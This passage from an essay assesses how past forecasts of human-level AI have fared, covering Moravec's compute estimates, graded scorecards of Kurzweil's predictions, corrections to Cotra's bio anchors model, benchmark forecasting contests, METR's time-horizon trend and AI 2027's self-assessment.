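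Moravec's date for human-level AI itself is less clear. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary Moravec promises it for about 2010, the date of the supercomputer. But a heading in *Mind Children* reads "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, and Moravec later wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Neither of those dates has passed.

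An earlier forecast by Moravec failed. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he argued that the million-fold gap could close in ten years and that machines might match people "perhaps by the next decade". That would have required computing power to double every six months. Moravec had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, but nobody funded one, and AI researchers' computers stayed at about the same speed until around 1990. He had estimated what engineers could build, but the date also depended on whether anyone would pay for it. Good's dates moved too, but Moravec explained his changes with figures that a reader can check.

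### Kurzweil's report cards

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also relied on the growth of computing power, but he went on to predict what people would do with it. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them in random order. They counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. *Assessing Kurzweil* adds results from a second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, whose grading was less rigorous because it wasn't randomized. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

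| Predictions for | Who graded them | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Armstrong and colleagues' nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2009 | Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned | 94% and 86% | The rest |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

The remaining answers in the volunteers' gradings were "cannot decide".

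Kurzweil scored his own predictions at least twice as high as the independent graders did. He had a financial reason to want a good result. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that his businesses depended on the credibility of his vision. One of them, Singularity University, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course.

A score of 42% is hard to judge because nobody graded a comparable list by someone else. Armstrong and colleagues found it impressive, since many of the predictions were specific and looked ten years ahead. The 2019 score is much less impressive. Some of the worst failures concerned virtual reality, such as the prediction of telephone calls with three-dimensional images so realistic that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. Faster computers were not enough for this, because companies also had to build comfortable equipment that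 people wanted.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended paying more attention to Kurzweil's trend than to his judgement, but they did not accept all of his theory. Kurzweil claimed that a single law of accelerating returns governed both computing and the evolution of life. They argued that in a slightly different history, a meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years, so its pace can't follow from any such law. They found it much harder to imagine a technological civilization whose computers had not improved exponentially over the past fifty years.

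Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a machine will pass for human in conversation by 2029, which is three years away. Even if that happens, it would be a narrower achievement than human-level AI.

### One wrong number in Cotra's model

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a humanlike mind, but not the power needed to train one. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A computer with the speed Moravec called for in 1988 would take more than 60,000 years to perform that many.

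In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI might arrive, roughly meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train such a system, including one based on the human brain and another based on all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution. She gave each guess a weight, then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, based on how fast she expected spending to rise, chips to become cheaper and better algorithms to reduce the number of operations needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that she found a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

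Researchers can check the growth rates behind those dates, though not yet the dates themselves. In 2025 John Crox checked them for Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, using data from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, then applied the results to Cotra's original in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Alexander helped write AI 2027, which forecast much faster progress, so he is not a neutral judge, but the figures are not his own.

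Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 3 times. She also left out the growing length of training runs. According to Alexander, she and Davidson expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

The difference in growth rates has a large effect on the date. Astral Codex Ten puts the required increase at about a trillionfold, which would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Crox's full recalculation of Davidson's version moved its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

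Alexander counts this in the method's favour, since 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect. But it shows only that the corrected model matches current opinion. If human-level AI arrives in the 2050s, Cotra's original date will have been more accurate than the corrected one.

Her estimate of algorithmic progress was wrong partly because she had little data. She relied mainly on a single study of image recognition, which implied that efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year. She then chose a slower rate, in part because researchers can't directly optimize the training of a system nobody has built. This made the error worse, but the study's rate would also have been far too low. She told readers that she had done "very little research" into this part of the model, and a critic who blogs as Nostalgebraist singled it out as a reason for caution.

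Another of her inputs was an estimate of how much less efficient AI would be than the brain, based on comparisons between natural and artificial devices, such as kidneys and dialysis machines, or leaves and solar panels. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have given very similar answers twenty years earlier or later. They therefore provide little evidence about how close AI was in 2020. The same is true of Kahneman's remark that people are noisy thinkers.

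*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* makes a broader criticism of combining rough guesses, which often works because the errors partly cancel. If a forecaster multiplies five numbers that are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. If all five are off in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 32. Cotra's errors in the growth rates mostly pushed the forecast towards a later date. Averaging a guess with others also doesn't make it informative if it has no real connection with the answer, which the critic thinks is true of the guess based on evolution.

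In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her estimates of the chance of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. She had seen faster progress than she expected, and thought training might need less computation than she had assumed. She also used a less demanding definition of transformative AI, which makes the predicted date earlier even if AI progress has not sped up.

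### Forecasts of test scores and task lengths

Test scores are a more direct measure of what AI can do than computing power. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organized a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, the mathematics and general-knowledge tests that the 2022 tournament also used. They were free to use their own judgement, but they had to give probabilities for exact results on set dates. Steinhardt graded the first year himself in 2022:

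| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected a score of about 52% on MATH in 2025, so AI made nearly four years of expected progress in one. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected even that much. A trend line would not have helped, because MATH was a new test with almost no past scores to extend. AI fell short of the forecasters' prediction on the altered images, so they did not underestimate it on every test.

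In March 2025, METR published estimates of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimates were based on about 170 tasks, mostly in software. The longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly an hour. METR calculated that, if the trend continued, within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

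A month is about 167 working hours, so the horizon has to double about 7.4 times to grow from one hour to a month. At seven months per doubling, that takes until the middle of 2029. But the horizon had been doubling about every four months since 2024, and at that rate it reaches a month in the summer of 2027. The forecaster's choice of how much of the past to include therefore moves the date by nearly two years.

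METR's later measurements favour the shorter doubling time. By February 2026, a year after the one-hour result, the seven-month trend implied a horizon of about 3.3 hours and the four-month trend implied 8 hours. METR measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR then gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but warned that its tests cannot reliably measure anything longer. This makes the trend much harder to check, long before it reaches tasks that take a month.

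Cotra, who now works at METR, underestimated the pace of AI progress even with this information. On 14 January 2026 she made forecasts for the end of the year, and by early March she considered her estimate for software tasks much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). That summer she also thought AI had disproved her prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but when she looked more closely, she found the result more ambiguous (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

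A long time horizon does not mean that AI can do a person's job. METR's tasks have clear goals and a computer can score most of them, while clients and colleagues often want things that are harder to specify. AI still fails at more than half of the freelance jobs on the Remote Labor Index. Someone who extends METR's trend to a one-month time horizon is predicting success on month-long tasks of the kind METR uses, and needs a separate argument to conclude that AI will reach human level.

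### AI 2027, graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this month-by-month story, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group supported the dates with forecasting models that drew partly on METR's trend. Some of the story's authors expected slower progress, including Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then 2031.

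In February 2026 the authors graded the story's predictions for 2025. Progress on the quantities they could measure had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in about March 2028. The authors chose how to score their own work, so this is weaker evidence than an independent grading. But they graded themselves less generously than Kurzweil's reviewers graded him, and admitted that events were moving more slowly than the story had predicted.

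Forecasters at AI Futures Project have moved their own dates both later and earlier. In July 2025, after corrections to the forecasting model, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for software. In August 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

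Two people can also get different dates from the same forecasting model. The group's website at first showed results based on Lifland's assumptions but now defaults to Kokotajlo's. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the group made the change to reduce confusion after newspaper coverage.

### Do models beat expert judgement?

Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2014 that forecasts based on models were better than those based only on expert intuition. They relied partly on studies in which formulas matched or beat clinicians' predictions. But researchers could fit those formulas to many patients whose outcomes they knew, while no one can fit a model to past arrivals of human-level AI because there haven't been any.

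Armstrong and colleagues' own five case studies give little support to the claim that forecasts built on trends and models do better than opinion. Only Kurzweil's predictions relied heavily on measured trends, and volunteers later judged his predictions for 2019 much more harshly than those for 2009, which had impressed Armstrong's team. The team also admired Dreyfus's 1965 critique, which extended a pattern of early success and later difficulty but contained no numerical model.

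The later cases give the claim more support, but only for some parts of a forecast. Moravec did well on the price of computing, for which he had decades of data. Cotra did well on spending and chip prices, but badly on algorithms, for which she had one main study. She also seems to have responded to the evidence sooner than AI researchers did. In 2022 she revised her forecast to give transformative AI an even chance of arriving by about 2040, twenty years earlier than the date that researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave that year for machines that could do every task. By December 2024 the researchers' date was within two years of hers. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two definitions differ and Cotra's revision included a good deal of judgement.

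Forecasts built on trends or models still depend on judgement about what level of progress is enough to produce AI. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues describe an expert who uses Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to predict when computers will reach a certain power. The law may be reliable, but the reader still has to trust the expert's opinion that this much power will produce AI. People who work on such forecasts disagree widely about how far off AI is. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively, until AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

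Trends can also break without warning. Around 2024, AI companies began improving their models substantially by letting them compute for longer before answering, instead of relying mainly on bigger training runs. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* presents this as a change in the relationship that Cotra's forecast depended on, while Alexander thinks it was too small to have been a major cause of her error. This change sped up progress, but a shortage of chips or electricity could slow it just as unexpectedly, since a curve fitted to past data can't account for a shortage that hasn't happened yet.

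Other people can find mistakes in a technical forecast before its date arrives, which is its clearest advantage. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal examined the code behind AI 2027 and criticized one of its growth curves, which produced early dates almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The AI 2027 team acknowledged several of his criticisms and revised its model. Crox could change Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress without discarding the rest of her work, and anyone who expects that progress to slow can enter a lower number and see how much later the date becomes. Readers can't test Kahneman's statement that AI would clearly win in this way, because he gave no growth rate or threshold.
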